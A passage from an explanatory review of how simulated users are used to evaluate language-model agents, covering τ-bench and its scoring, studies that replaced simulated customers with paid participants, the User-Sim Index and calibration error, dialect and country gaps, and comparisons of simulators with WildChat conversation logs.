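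*SPINE* runs for up to 25 turns, and its simulated user writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. The user can attack a weak argument or exploit a concession, but different models then face different objections. A model that explains itself at length gives the user more to attack, so it may give in sooner because it faced a stronger challenge. Scripted objections are better for comparing models or wordings, while adaptive ones are better for testing whether a determined user could change a model's answer.

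### A customer with a hidden goal

In τ-bench, which Yao and other researchers released in 2024, the simulated user wants to get something done and the model under test is a customer-service agent. The agent can use tools, which are software functions that look up or change records in a database. It also has to follow a written policy. According to *CAST* (2026), the original benchmark has two parts:

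| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Customers in the database | 500 | 500 |
| Other records | 50 products, 1,000 orders | 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |

In an invented example of such a task, a customer's instructions are to return a kettle and a lamp from a three-item order, ask for the refund on a gift card, accept the original payment method if the agent refuses, and find out the refund amount. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method and requires the customer's confirmation. The agent sees the policy but not the instructions. It has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order, explain the rule, get confirmation and use the right tool.

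The designers script the customer's goal and the relevant facts, but the simulated user chooses the words, decides when to mention each fact, and has to react to whatever the agent says. It has more freedom than the user in the snowball problem, who only has to provide the next fact. Its mistakes can also do more damage. If the simulated customer mistakenly agrees to keep the lamp, the agent will process the wrong return even though the agent has done everything right.

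According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a program scores the agent by checking whether the final database is identical to the one correct result. In this example, the order must show a return of the kettle and the lamp with a refund to the original card. The program also checks whether the agent's messages contain the required information by searching for exact text, such as "54.98". The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

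Like the basket check in the grocer's test, this method misses most misconduct that doesn't affect the database. It also depends on every task having one correct outcome. If the policy forbids the customer's request and the checks require no particular information, an agent that did nothing would pass, because the correct result is an unchanged database. The text search can also reject a good answer, such as one that gives the refund as "just under 55 dollars".

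*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks with no solution or no single correct outcome, even after revisions. Each airline task is worth two percentage points, so five unsolvable tasks would limit a perfect agent to 90%. *J-tau* also reports that τ-bench combines its scores in a flawed way that makes some models look better than they are.

### Success every time

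A business needs an agent that succeeds consistently, so τ-bench measures how often an agent would pass the same task several times in a row. If the agent passes a task in c of n trials, the score for k trials, as given in *FAMA* (2026), is

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The fraction is the chance that k trials picked at random from the n were all successful. If an agent returns the kettle and lamp correctly in three of four trials, its score for one trial is 3/4. For two trials it is C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 3/6, or 50%.

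Suppose one agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the others, while a second agent passes each task in four of eight trials. Both score 50% on a single trial. If the score is instead the chance that four trials drawn from the eight all pass, the first agent still scores 50%, but the second scores 1/70, or about 1.4%. Laban and colleagues' measures of aptitude and unreliability also distinguish these two kinds of agent.

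However, pass^k also makes the score more sensitive to mistakes by the simulated user. Suppose the user's mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, cause a random 5% of conversations to fail. An agent that never makes a mistake would then score about 95% for one trial and 66% for eight (0.95⁸). Because failures caused by the user and by the agent lower the score in the same way, researchers need to read the failed conversations to find out who made the mistake.

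τ²-bench, a successor, gives the simulated user tools of its own. It adds 114 telecom tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), in which the user and the agent can both act. For example, the agent might ask a customer whose phone has no connection to check a setting and change it. The agent can't do this itself, so it has to give instructions that the customer can follow. The tools also restrict the simulated user in a useful way, since it can report what the phone actually shows instead of inventing a plausible answer. *J-tau*, from October 2026, describes τ-bench as including the telecom tasks alongside the retail and airline ones. Another extension, τ-trait, varies the customer's personality and adds telehealth.

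A more elaborate simulation is not necessarily more realistic, so researchers have also replaced the simulated customer with people, as in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026).

### How often users behave this way

The comparison with the list of pieces is strong evidence that withholding details can make models fail. The effect on ordinary use depends on how often people withhold them. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of conversations when users give all the details at once and in 65% when they reveal them gradually. If one user in ten reveals them gradually, the overall success rate is 87.5%. If half of users do, it is 77.5%. The experiment can measure the success rate for each kind of user, but it can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers decided how many of the simulated users would withhold details.

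Laban and colleagues cite two earlier studies that offer some evidence on real users. One found that incomplete requests are common in public chat logs, and that minor and severe omissions are about equally frequent. In the other, researchers hired people to put complete questions to a chatbot in their own words, and the participants passed on all the information only 34% of the time. Leaving out facts therefore seems to be common, but many real users never supply them, whereas the simulated user always does if the conversation continues long enough.

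Research on objections has a similar gap. SYCON-Bench has every user object, so it can't show how many real users would object even once. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how real and simulated users reply after a model disagrees with them, starting from the same real conversations. This kind of comparison is needed to estimate how often a model will face the pressure that the experiments apply.

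Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem, because real users get frustrated, misunderstand terms and change their minds. But real users can also correct the model's wrong assumptions immediately, which would make failures less frequent. Running more of the same simulations can't show which effect is larger, because that depends on what real people would have written.

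## Experiments that put people in the simulator's place

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to have people write the user's messages and keep the rest of the benchmark the same. Two studies from 2026 did this with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a simulated customer (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In one, 451 people played the customers in all 165 tasks, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with most simulators. The other, *Lost in Simulation*, used only 18 tasks but recruited people in four countries. It found that simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder, and moderately difficult tasks look easier, than they were with people.

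### The two designs

| | 451-person study | *Lost in Simulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 retail, 50 airline | 18 retail |
| Participants | 451, all in the US | about 360 in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | up to 77.8% | 50.0% on the same tasks |

In the 451-person study, three separately recruited batches of people each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations in total. Participants read the customer's instructions, chatted with the agent, typed a command when they thought they were finished, and filled in a survey. Then 31 language models, including four trained specifically to imitate people, played the same customers. The three batches let the researchers measure how much one group of people differs from another, which sets a realistic ceiling on how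 closely any simulator can match people.

The researchers kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly and taken the survey seriously. To check this screening, one researcher labeled 51 conversations. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher would have kept and accepted 2 of the other 11. The screening was meant to remove careless work, but it may also have made the participants look more like simulators, since real customers can be careless too.

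*Lost in Simulation* selected tasks by difficulty. The researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible result, from no successes to five. The 50% success rate with simulated users therefore results from this selection. In one of the hardest tasks, the customer wants to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for the 1,000 ml one they ordered recently, and will accept a different material if that exact bottle is unavailable. Each participant did four tasks. The researchers removed names and personality hints from the instructions so that neither people nor simulators would act out a character.

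### Shorter and blunter messages

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight.

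The 451-person study measured such differences along four dimensions, mostly by counting words and phrases in the customer's messages. The table gives one or two of the measures for each dimension.

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of fewer than three words | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
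| Information | Identifiers per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages with a hedge such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change course, as in "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

The simulators don't all err in the same direction. UserLM-8B, one of the specialized models, hedged in only 3.0% of its messages. It used phrases of certainty, such as "definitely", in 10.6% of them, while people used such phrases in 1.0% of theirs.

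Some differences between simulated and human customers could affect whether the agent succeeds. In an airline task, the agent pointed out that the reservation it had found was not for the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized and asked for help finding the right reservation, but still told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. A person in a similar position was less pleasant but prevented the mistake by replying "No" and then repeating that it was the wrong reservation.

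*Lost in Simulation* found similar habits. Its simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. However, messages and conversations were similar in average length, so a researcher who checked only average length would have thought the simulation was realistic.

Word counts are a crude measure of behavior. The 451-person study, for example, uses dashes as a sign of formal writing. It also measures reactions to errors across all of the customer's messages, not just those that follow an error. A simulator that became annoyed at random could therefore score as well as one that became annoyed only when the agent made a mistake.

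### How the User-Sim Index works

The 451-person study combines its measures into a single score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of its six parts are the behavioral dimensions. For each, the researchers compare the simulator's measures with people's using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If hᵢ is the value of measure i for people and sᵢ is its value for the simulator, the usual formula is

Dice = 2 Σ min(hᵢ, sᵢ) / Σ (hᵢ + sᵢ).

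The score is 1 if all the values are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. For short messages alone, GPT-4o would get 2 × 1.0 / (29.0 + 1.0) = 0.07. For polite messages alone, it would get 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) = 0.48.

The fifth part is based on calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. In the version that *Lost in Simulation* uses, the tasks are first sorted into groups by difficulty. If pᵢ is the success rate with people in group i, qᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is that group's share of the human conversations, then

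calibration error = Σ wᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The gaps are absolute values, so overestimates in one group can't cancel underestimates in another. The sixth part of the index measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match those of the people who did the same task.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. It scored 45.1 for communication style, 86.6 for information, 74.5 for clarification, 87.6 for reactions and 74.3 for its survey answers. Its calibration error was 0.119, which becomes 100 × (1 − 0.119) = 88.1. The index is the plain average:

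(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

People scored 92.7 when compared with other people in the same way. DeepSeek fell furthest below people in communication style, where people scored 87.4 and no simulator exceeded 60.8. More capable models were not consistently more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's 61.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 62.1.

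The index is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants accurate success rates. A simulator that inflated the agent's success rate by 12 points in every group of tasks would lose only 2 points on the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error, 0.081, the same as between two batches of people, but its index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest average on the four behavioral dimensions and a calibration error of 0.172. Across all 31 simulators, the rank correlation between a high behavioral average and a low calibration error is only about 0.13. In these data, how much a simulator sounds like a customer is nearly unrelated to whether it makes tasks as hard as a customer would, much as realism was nearly unrelated to ranking quality in Zerhoudi's study of simulated search users.

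### Why the agent succeeds less often with people

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. The margin of error for the 495 human conversations is about four points either way, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences but not one of 14 points. The agent did worse with the four specialized models than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty following the complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

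Simulators from later in 2026 seem to inflate the results further. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates between 82.4% and 84.4% with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the customers. But it compares these with the same 63.6% for human customers, who had talked to GPT-5.2, and describes the agent as GPT-5.5. If the agents were different, part of the gap reflects a better agent.

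The 451-person study describes simulation as an "easy mode" in which customers volunteer information, stay calm and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. This is plausible, and the wrong-reservation example shows how it could matter. But the researchers did not vary these habits one at a time to see which raised the success rate. If unrealistic behavior were the main cause, the simulators that behaved most like people should also have had the most accurate success rates, and the correlation of 0.13 gives little sign of that.

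Another possibility is that simulators follow their instructions more exactly than people do. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to determine who had caused each failure. It attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone and 40.0% to the user alone. With people, it attributed 24.5% to the agent alone and 62.2% to the user alone. It found both at fault in 2.2% of the failures with simulated users and 11.1% of those with people.

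The agent, GPT-4o, was at least partly responsible for 51.1% of the failures with simulated users and 35.6% of those with people. Multiplying these shares by the overall failure rates (50% with simulated users and about 55% with US participants) suggests that the agent's mistakes contributed to failure in about 26% of simulated conversations and 20% of human ones. The samples are small, and the failed human conversations may not all have been with US participants, but there is no sign that GPT-4o made more mistakes with people. The people more often misread their instructions or carried out only part of them.

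τ-bench accepts only one final result, so a participant who overlooks part of the instructions will cause a failure even if the agent does everything they ask. Actual customers also make mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, but they have no instructions to misread. The 63.6% success rate may therefore not be the true one, and higher rates aren't necessarily inflated.

A simulator can also produce the same success rate as human users even though its conversations fail for different reasons. If it is too cooperative but sometimes forgets an order number, the first fault raises the rate and the second lowers it, so the two could cancel out and make the average look well calibrated.

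### A different simulator, a different score

*Lost in Simulation* also contains a simpler experiment that involves no people. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent, ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four user models, and got these average success rates:

| User model | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
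| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

Changing the customer raised the agent's score by almost nine points. On the retail leaderboard in Sierra's *τ-bench* (2024), the benchmark's public code release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 69.2% and GPT-4o scores 60.4%, a similar difference of 8.8 points. A company that tested its old agent with one simulator and its new agent with another could easily mistake the effect of the simulator for an improvement in the agent.

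The researchers say they can't tell why Sonnet 4.5 makes the tasks easier. It may follow the instructions better, or it may have seen τ-bench tasks during training, since the benchmark had been public for more than a year when the model came out. Either way, a τ-bench score is hard to interpret unless the report also names the user model.

### What the customers thought

The survey in the 451-person study asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, how efficient and human it seemed, and whether they would use it again. The researchers compared people's answers with those of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 rated the experience higher than people did, by an average of 1.11 points for seeming human and 0.83 for willingness to use the agent again, but rated task success slightly lower, by 0.15 points. A developer relying on such feedback would think customers liked the agent more than they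 do.

τ-bench's own automatic check also disagreed with people. Of the conversations that it failed, people judged 70.6% to be successful. Of those it passed, they judged 33% to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, which leaves 67% that they considered a success. People were therefore about as likely to be satisfied with a failed conversation as with one that passed. Their ratings on the other survey questions were also nearly the same for the two groups.

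The researchers conclude that the automatic check misses most of what people care about. This is true of people's experience, which the check was not designed to measure, but people are not always better judges of task success. A customer who asks for a refund to one card can't see that the agent has sent it to another, and will report success if the agent says the request was completed. People may also count a correct refusal as a failure because they did not get what they wanted. The check passed 81% of the conversations in which people said that a policy had blocked their request, and many of those passes were probably right, because agents in τ-bench are supposed to enforce its policies.

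The check is also clearly at fault in some cases. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page about the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictory policies. With three people per task, that would affect 72 of the 495 human conversations. Simulated users face the same faulty tasks, so the faults affect the comparison between people and simulators less than they affect either success rate alone.

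### Underestimates and overestimates

For US participants, *Lost in Simulation* reports a calibration error of 15.1 points. More than half of it comes from two of the six groups of tasks. In one, the agent had failed in all five simulated runs but succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. In the other, it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs (60%) but in only 39.0% of conversations with people. The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

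Some of this pattern could come from how they formed the groups. Suppose the agent has a 15% chance of completing a task with a simulated customer. It will fail all five runs 44% of the time (0.85⁵), which puts the task in the 0% group. A new measurement will probably be higher, even with the same simulator. This effect, called regression to the mean, raises results in groups chosen for low scores and lowers them in groups chosen for high ones.

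The following estimate of its size is a calculation from published figures, not a result of either study. Sierra's leaderboard gives GPT-4o's chance of passing the same retail task once, twice, three times and four times in a row as 60.4%, 49.1%, 43.0% and 38.3%. Assume that each task has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The first two figures imply that a is about 0.54 and b about 0.35. The curve then predicts 43.1% and 39.2% for three and four passes, close to the actual figures. After k successes in five runs, the expected success rate in a repeat is

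(k + a) / (5 + a + b) ≈ (k + 0.54) / 5.9.

| Success in the first five simulated runs | Expected in a simulated repeat | With US participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean would therefore account for less than a third of the rise in the hardest group. It explains none of the drop in the 60% group, because GPT-4o's average on all the retail tasks is also about 60%.

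Chance is a more serious problem for the 60% group. Each group has only three tasks, and five runs give a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. Under the same assumptions, the true average for three tasks from the 60% group has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, as large as the gap the researchers found. For three tasks from the 0% group, the margin is about 12 points, and the result with people is 22 points above what a repeat should give. So the underestimate on the hardest tasks is probably real, but the overestimate on the moderately difficult ones could have arisen by chance from which three tasks were chosen.

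One possible reason for the underestimate is that a simulator tends to do the same thing every time. If GPT-4o reads the water bottle instructions in a way that leads to the wrong exchange, it may do so in all five runs. People will vary in how they read them, and some will choose the exchange the designers intended.

Chance also affects the overall calibration error. According to the same calculation, even a perfect simulator would have an expected error of 8 or 9 points with so few tasks and runs. The calibration error between batches of real people in the 451-person study was similar, at 0.081 (8.1 points). The 15.1 points for US participants should therefore be compared with a floor of about 8, not with 0.

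The two studies' results also differ less than they seem to. The average success rate of 45.2% and the calibration error of 15.1 imply that the agent also did worse with people in the other four groups, by about 10 points on average. The simulated customers therefore made the tasks too easy in five of the six groups, which resembles the general inflation in the 451-person study. The exception is the group of tasks that the agent never completed in simulation, where its success rate with people could not be lower.

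### Dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* recruited two groups in the US: White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English, and Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The agent did considerably worse with the AAVE speakers.

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
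|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The overall difference of 11 points remained statistically significant (p < 0.001) after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI, use of AI and task difficulty. The gap was larger in the older groups and reached almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over. Only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part, compared with about 40 people in each of the other groups, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

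The agent chose the right action but got details wrong, such as the item or payment method, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have had trouble understanding the dialect, but the study doesn't establish this, because race and dialect always went together in the two groups and people don't necessarily type to a customer-service agent in the dialect they usually speak. A direct test would send the agent the same requests in both dialects.

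The difference in calibration error is not separate evidence that simulators imitate one group better than the other. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, which average 50%. The agent succeeded with AAVE speakers 39.4% of the time, so their calibration error had to be at least 10.6 points, whatever the simulator's messages were like. For speakers of Standard American English, the success rate was 50.6% and the minimum error was 0.6 points. A shop that relied on the simulated score would still overestimate how well its agent serves AAVE speakers.

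Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, with no statistically significant differences between countries. Calibration errors ranged from 15.6 in Kenya to 18.9 in India. In all three countries, simulation overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

### Better prompts and better training

Prompting the simulator to behave more like a person did not close the gap in the 451-person study. *Lost in Simulation* reports mixed results from two such attempts.

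In the first, the researchers told GPT-4o to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation and reran the 18 tasks. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyan participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerian participants. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group, which the researchers take as a sign that the results are sensitive to the prompt. But under the same assumptions about task difficulty, about ten would have moved if the original prompt had been rerun. Overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of only three conversations out of 90.

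In the second, they gave the simulated customer a typical first name and home city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. The simulated customers did not write noticeably differently, so it is unclear what, if anything, the names and cities changed. With three tasks per group and five runs per task, changes of this size could be due to chance.

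Training a model on human behavior looks more promising. *OdysSim* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter simulator on the same tasks, and it scored 93.2 for its reactions to errors, almost the same as people's 93.5. Phan and colleagues trained simulators on human conversations and on people's own explanations of why they sent each message. They also taught the simulators 13 kinds of awkward behavior, such as gradually changing the requirements or failing to answer the agent's questions.

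Phan and colleagues report that all the purpose-built simulators they tested brought the agent within 10.3 points of the success rate measured with people, while the ready-made models were off by at least 14.9. Two of the ready-made models, both small Qwen models, made the agent do much worse, so making customers more difficult can't explain all of the improvement. But the uncertainty about which agent they used matters here too. If it was stronger than GPT-5.2, it should do better with a realistic customer than GPT-5.2 did with people, and a simulator that matched the 63.6% exactly would be too difficult.

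### People who were also playing a part

Like the simulators, the participants in both studies were standing in for customers. They didn't own the air purifier and wouldn't lose money if the refund went to the wrong card. A real customer with a broken appliance may argue harder, look for the receipt or give up and phone the shop. *Lost in Simulation* told participants to try to complete every request, not to invent information, and to open with an email address that identified the customer. These rules make the conversations comparable with simulated ones but rule out much of what real customers do.

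Role play could bias the results in either direction. Paid participants may type short answers to finish quickly, which could explain some of the 29% of messages that were very short. They also have to look up facts in the instructions that a real customer would know, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. But they are less likely to get angry, because the order isn't theirs. In the 451-person study, participants could see some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and searches, which customers usually can't, and some of them found the replies long-winded as a result.

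Researchers have nevertheless begun to treat these conversations as a standard for human behavior. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reused 483 of the 495 conversations to evaluate new simulators, leaving out the other 12 because a later version of the benchmark had dropped their tasks. If developers tune simulators to match these conversations, the simulators will also reproduce any peculiarities of paid role play.

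Each study also had people talk to only one agent. The 451-person study repeated part of the simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of five simulators on the index stayed almost the same, but no people talked to that agent. The results therefore can't show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. If simulation adds 20 points to the scores of agents that depend on clear instructions and only 5 to those of agents that ask good questions, it may rank the agents wrongly, and a company could choose an agent that its customers find harder to use.

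## Comparisons with recorded human conversations

The people who replaced simulated customers in the τ-bench experiments were paid to follow instructions. Logs of ordinary chatbot use record people pursuing their own goals, so they are better evidence of how users write. But researchers can rarely tell from a log whether the user got what they wanted. They can therefore use logs to check whether simulated users resemble real ones, but usually not to check whether testing a model with simulated users gives it the right score.

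### What the public logs contain

Most of these comparisons use WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in exchange for permission to record and publish their conversations. The latest edition covers April 2023 to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023 in which visitors to Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site tried out various models.

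Both logs leave out anyone who used chatbots only through their own account, a phone app or an employer's system. They also leave out people who didn't want strangers to read their conversations, so confidential work and painful personal matters are probably underrepresented. Many studies then drop every conversation that isn't in English.

Some of the recorded users were hardly having a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that 81,196 of WildChat's 478,498 English conversations contained the same prompt template. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations, with an average of about 2.4 turns, judging by the number of training examples they made from them.

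Most users in conversation logs soon stop, so studies of multi-turn behavior tend to select longer conversations. People average 4.31 turns in the WildChat data used by *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), and about seven in a set of 1,000 conversations chosen because the user spent at least four turns on one task. Results from such sets describe users who kept going.

Researchers compare simulated users with recorded human conversations in two main ways. They can give the simulator a real conversation up to some point and compare its next message with what the person wrote. This keeps the earlier conversation the same but tests only one message. Or they can summarize what the person wanted, give the simulator that goal, and let it hold a whole new conversation with a chatbot.

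### Measuring the gap for 24 simulators

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, used the second approach. They wanted to know whether a simulator reproduces the whole range of users, including those who explain everything at once and those who send three words at a time. Their method has five steps:

1. Take 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, each with a summary of the user's goal written by GPT-4o.
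2. Give each goal to the simulator, which then talks to a fixed assistant, Qwen3.5-122B.
3. Have a language model describe the user's behavior in every real and simulated conversation, including how they make requests, respond to the assistant, provide background and express themselves.
4. Convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behavior.
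5. Compare how the real and simulated conversations are spread over the clusters.

An invented example with three clusters shows how the last step works:

| Behavior | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short commands | 60% | 20% |
| Detailed requests | 30% | 30% |
| Enthusiastic thanks | 10% | 50% |

If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

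KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)).

It is large when the simulator rarely does something that real users often do. Swapping P and Q gives a measure of the opposite fault, behavior that is common in simulation but rare among people. The Jensen–Shannon divergence covers both by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

In the example, M is 40%, 30% and 30%, and JS is 0.18 with base-2 logarithms. JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

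To find out how much two groups of real users differ, the researchers matched each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. These are the JS values for that comparison and for some of the 24 simulators:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
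| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators were far from the human baseline. Many were much closer to each other, with a JS below 0.10 in 30% of the comparisons between simulators. Testing an assistant with several simulators may therefore add less variety than it seems to. Mixing two simulators helped slightly, as JS fell to 0.226 when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each played some of the coding users.

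The descriptions also showed that the coding users Gemini simulated were too friendly and grateful and too rarely terse or commanding, though they asked for alternatives and pointed out errors much as people did.

The ranking of simulators is fairly reliable, since it changed little when the researchers varied the number of clusters or the clustering method. To check the clusters, they showed sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another, to 15 people, who picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. This supports the clustering but doesn't test whether the descriptions were accurate.

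The size of the gap is less certain. When the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to people. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, which is plausible, but the size of the gap still depends heavily on what is compared. The published numbers also don't quite fit the formulas. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the published JS is 0.248, but JS can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL values, which is about 0.13, or 0.19 if JS and KL use different logarithm bases. The researchers' adjustment to avoid dividing by zero may explain the discrepancy.

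A more basic problem is that the real and simulated users talked to different assistants. The people in WildChat used ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025, while the simulated users talked to the newer Qwen3.5. If Qwen gave better answers, even perfect simulated users would have complained less and thanked it more than the real users did with ChatGPT. The baseline doesn't account for this, because both groups of real users had talked to ChatGPT. Comparisons between simulators are safer, since all the simulators talked to the same assistant.

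### Eight dimensions of realism

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) also rebuilt conversations from their goals in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, but measured several kinds of behavior separately. Their framework, realsim, covers the user's message length, the purpose of each request, feedback to the assistant, emotion, vocabulary and readability, personal information, subject knowledge, and writing errors. They applied it to 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in 16 areas, from cybersecurity to songwriting.

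Each ready-made model played two versions of the user. The generic version was only "a human user", and the detailed version had an identity suited to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. Each distance in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated percentages for each category, so 0 is a perfect match.

| User | Words per conversation | Distance for feedback | Distance for personal information |
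|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM-8B | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, detailed | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones and revealed more about their relationships, past activities and plans. Both differences could make an assistant's task easier. In conversations about job applications, users simulated by GPT-4o-mini often asked how to improve a résumé, whereas real users more often told the chatbot to write or edit one. A benchmark based on these simulated users would therefore put too much weight on giving advice.

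The detailed identities made all three models' use of personal information less realistic. A person with diabetes who asks for a recipe may never mention the diagnosis, but a model whose prompt contains the diagnosis tends to mention it. GPT-5.2's messages tripled in length, to about 300 words each, compared with 21 for real users.

UserLM came closest on most measures, but it had two advantages. Its developers trained it on WildChat, which supplied part of the comparison set. Liu and colleagues also followed the developers' advice to discard any UserLM message longer than 25 words, so its short messages are partly the result of a filter. All the simulators had to continue for at least four turns and stop after ten, so the number of turns is also a weak test.

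Instructions can make a simulated user match people on one simple statistic while it still differs from them in other ways. In *Controllable User Simulation*, one prompted simulator averaged 8.62 turns, twice the human average of 4.31. Adding a length limit reduced this to 4.45, but the simulator's messages were still about 20 words shorter than people's. *AutoSim* reports a similar limit for search. Its default simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. New prompts changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones until the simulator was trained further.

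### UserLM: a model trained on the user's side

Developers normally train chat models to write the assistant's replies. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8B, to predict the user's next message from the user's goal and the conversation so far. After the last reply, the model had to predict a marker that ends the conversation. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 343,951 WildChat conversations. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant.

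They first measured perplexity, or how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely pieces of text at each step. On PRISM, a separate collection of human conversations, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4, while the best assistant model they compared it with had 20.8.

UserLM also stayed in its role more reliably than GPT-4o. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM. UserLM often ended conversations where the real user had, which GPT-4o almost never did.

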